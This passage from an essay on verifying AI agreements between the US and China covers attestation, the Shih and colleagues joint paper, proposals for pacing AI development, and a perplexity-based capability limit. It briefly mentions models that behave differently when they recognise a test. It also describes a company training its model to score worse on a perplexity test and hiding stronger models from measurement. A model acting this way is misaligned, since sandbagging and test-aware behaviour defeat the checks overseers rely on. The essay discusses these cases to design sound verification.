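| Main secrets at risk | Targets, tactics, weaknesses | Models, data, training methods |
| Owner | Armed forces | Mostly companies |

The most important difference may be how long a violation takes. If a forbidden run takes three months, a verifier that receives a suspicious report in the first week can still ask questions, send inspectors or recompute part of the work. The violation is also defined by a physical quantity, the number of operations, whereas the military pledge depends on what an officer was thinking.

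Large data centres are hard to hide, so the verifier can start with a fairly good list of places to check. There is no such list for command systems, so attesting the known ones does almost nothing to prove that no others exist. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit, which is plausible for the largest training runs. Scher and Thiergart chose limits on training computation as an example partly for convenience. They suggest that an ideal agreement might instead require international approval of a safety case, a reasoned argument that a system is safe, but they think AI safety is too poorly understood to discuss this in detail.

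The advantages shrink as the limit falls. For example, the 100 chips that could break MIRI's proposed limit would be easy to hide. The advantages also disappear for military data centres, which a state would not want inspected for many of the same reasons it would not want a command post inspected.

### The joint paper of November 2026

Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, the Safe AI Forum, which organises meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, published a paper on how the two countries might verify commitments on AI. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) has twelve authors, including researchers from both countries. It examines how to turn broad goals into "concrete, checkable claims", which the military pledge lacks, and describes oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary ways to check such claims.

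Most methods other researchers have proposed fit one of these three categories. Audits, inspections and interviews are forms of oversight. Signed execution records and zero-knowledge proofs are kinds of proof. Network taps, power meters and security features in chips are infrastructure. Attestation needs all three, because a signed report is a proof that depends on the chip's security features, and it means little until somebody has audited the software and inspected the building. The three approaches are therefore not fully independent, and a failure of physical inspection could undermine both proof and infrastructure.

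Shih and colleagues say that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries would accept requires more research and testing, as well as discussions with public authorities and companies. They also discuss how the two countries could develop mechanisms together in a way both trust. Joint research therefore looks like the most realistic early step. The two sides could begin with an openly available model on a few civilian servers, which would expose no secrets and could build on pilots such as Lucid's.

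Speakers on a panel at the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, expressed similar views in October about what could begin first. According to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested "selective sharing" of limited information about worrying incidents before trying to negotiate what each side must disclose. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested technical exchanges on how to test models that behave differently when they recognise a test, and how to build sandboxes that can contain them. Such exchanges would not require either country to accept a limit, but they could help with verification later, because signed test results would be more useful if the two countries agreed on better tests.

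James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, told the same panel that arms control is not a suitable framework at this stage because the two countries perceive the risks differently and lack the data that such negotiations need. He preferred to discuss standards, principles and guidelines. Lewis is probably right that a treaty would be premature now, but the lack of data is also a reason to start joint experiments. In 1963, the test-ban negotiators argued over whether to allow three inspections or seven while the capabilities of their instruments were still in dispute. Joint experiments could measure how often attestation and recomputation fail in honest use, which would give AI negotiators a better starting point.

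### The developers' request for tools to pace AI

AI developers have also shown interest in verification. On 28 July 2026, their leading figures asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development. Vice President JD Vance, when asked whether the United States would consider a pause if AI became intolerably risky, said he did not know, because China might not pause too. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* calls this an assurance dilemma, in which two rivals would both benefit from an agreement but neither can be sure the other will keep it.

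The dilemma gets worse as the gap between the two countries narrows, because a country with a small lead could lose it during a short pause that the other side secretly ignored. China Daily cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the top Chinese models were about 3% behind their American rivals on benchmark scores in early October 2026, compared with about 9% in May.

The companies would have to attest to different things depending on what they mean by pacing. If the rule slowed the growth of training runs, they would need records of the computation in each run. The records would have to link every stage of a model's training, or a company could divide one large run into several that each looked small. If the rule paused training altogether, they would need to show that every chip in the covered data centres was doing only permitted work.

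Pacing might also restrict the use of AI to develop better AI. Amodo mentions a related claim, that the model serving a company's own AI research has passed certain tests. This is harder to verify than a claim about a public service, because a model used only inside a laboratory has no outside users to request attestation reports, as WhatsApp users' phones do every day. The verifier would need its own right to request reports, and some way to know that researchers were not using another model elsewhere.

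Amodo says that some tools can check compliance with several rules, while others are closely tied to one claim. Until companies and governments decide which claims matter most, it makes sense to work first on tools that many rules would need, such as network taps, power monitors and proof that a machine's memory has been wiped. A tool designed for one form of pause could be useless if the two countries chose another.

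### The limits proposed by OpenAI's leaders

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a more specific proposal on 30 November 2026. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they want AI laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text, as the measure.

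To measure perplexity, a tester gives the model a text and records the probability that it assigned to each token before seeing it. If these probabilities are *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

For example, if a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. A better predictor has a lower perplexity, so a limit on ability would be a minimum perplexity.

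This is unusually easy to attest. Schnabl and colleagues' design for private audits could do it with little change, using a secret text as the test. A cryptographic proof could remove the need to trust the chip. At the rate Solberg reports for Sable, proving a 32-billion-parameter model's predictions on a million tokens would take one GPU a little over six hours and cost about $16. Proving a frontier model's predictions would cost considerably more, but probably not enough to prevent an occasional test.

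A company normally wants a good test score, but under this limit it would want its model to look worse at predicting text than it was. It might train the model to do badly on the kind of text in the test while keeping its other abilities.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic raised related objections on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity is easy to game and misses much of what makes models capable. Kaplan also thinks a limit on perplexity would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at solving problems without making it better at predicting text. To deal with this serious objection, the laboratories would also have to attest how much reinforcement learning each model had received, or agree on tests of what it can do.

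They would also have to account for models they had not submitted for measurement, since a company could test one model and keep a stronger one for its own researchers. Attestation could show that a particular monitoring program was running, but people would have to judge whether it met the requirement for adequate safeguards.

These checks would be easier among American companies than between states. The companies could all accept reports from NVIDIA's chips, a single government could punish cheating, and few companies would attack their own hardware as persistently as an intelligence agency could. But a limit on those companies alone would leave out Chinese developers, whose models are now close behind. Including them would require either a joint root of trust or equipment that does not depend on one.
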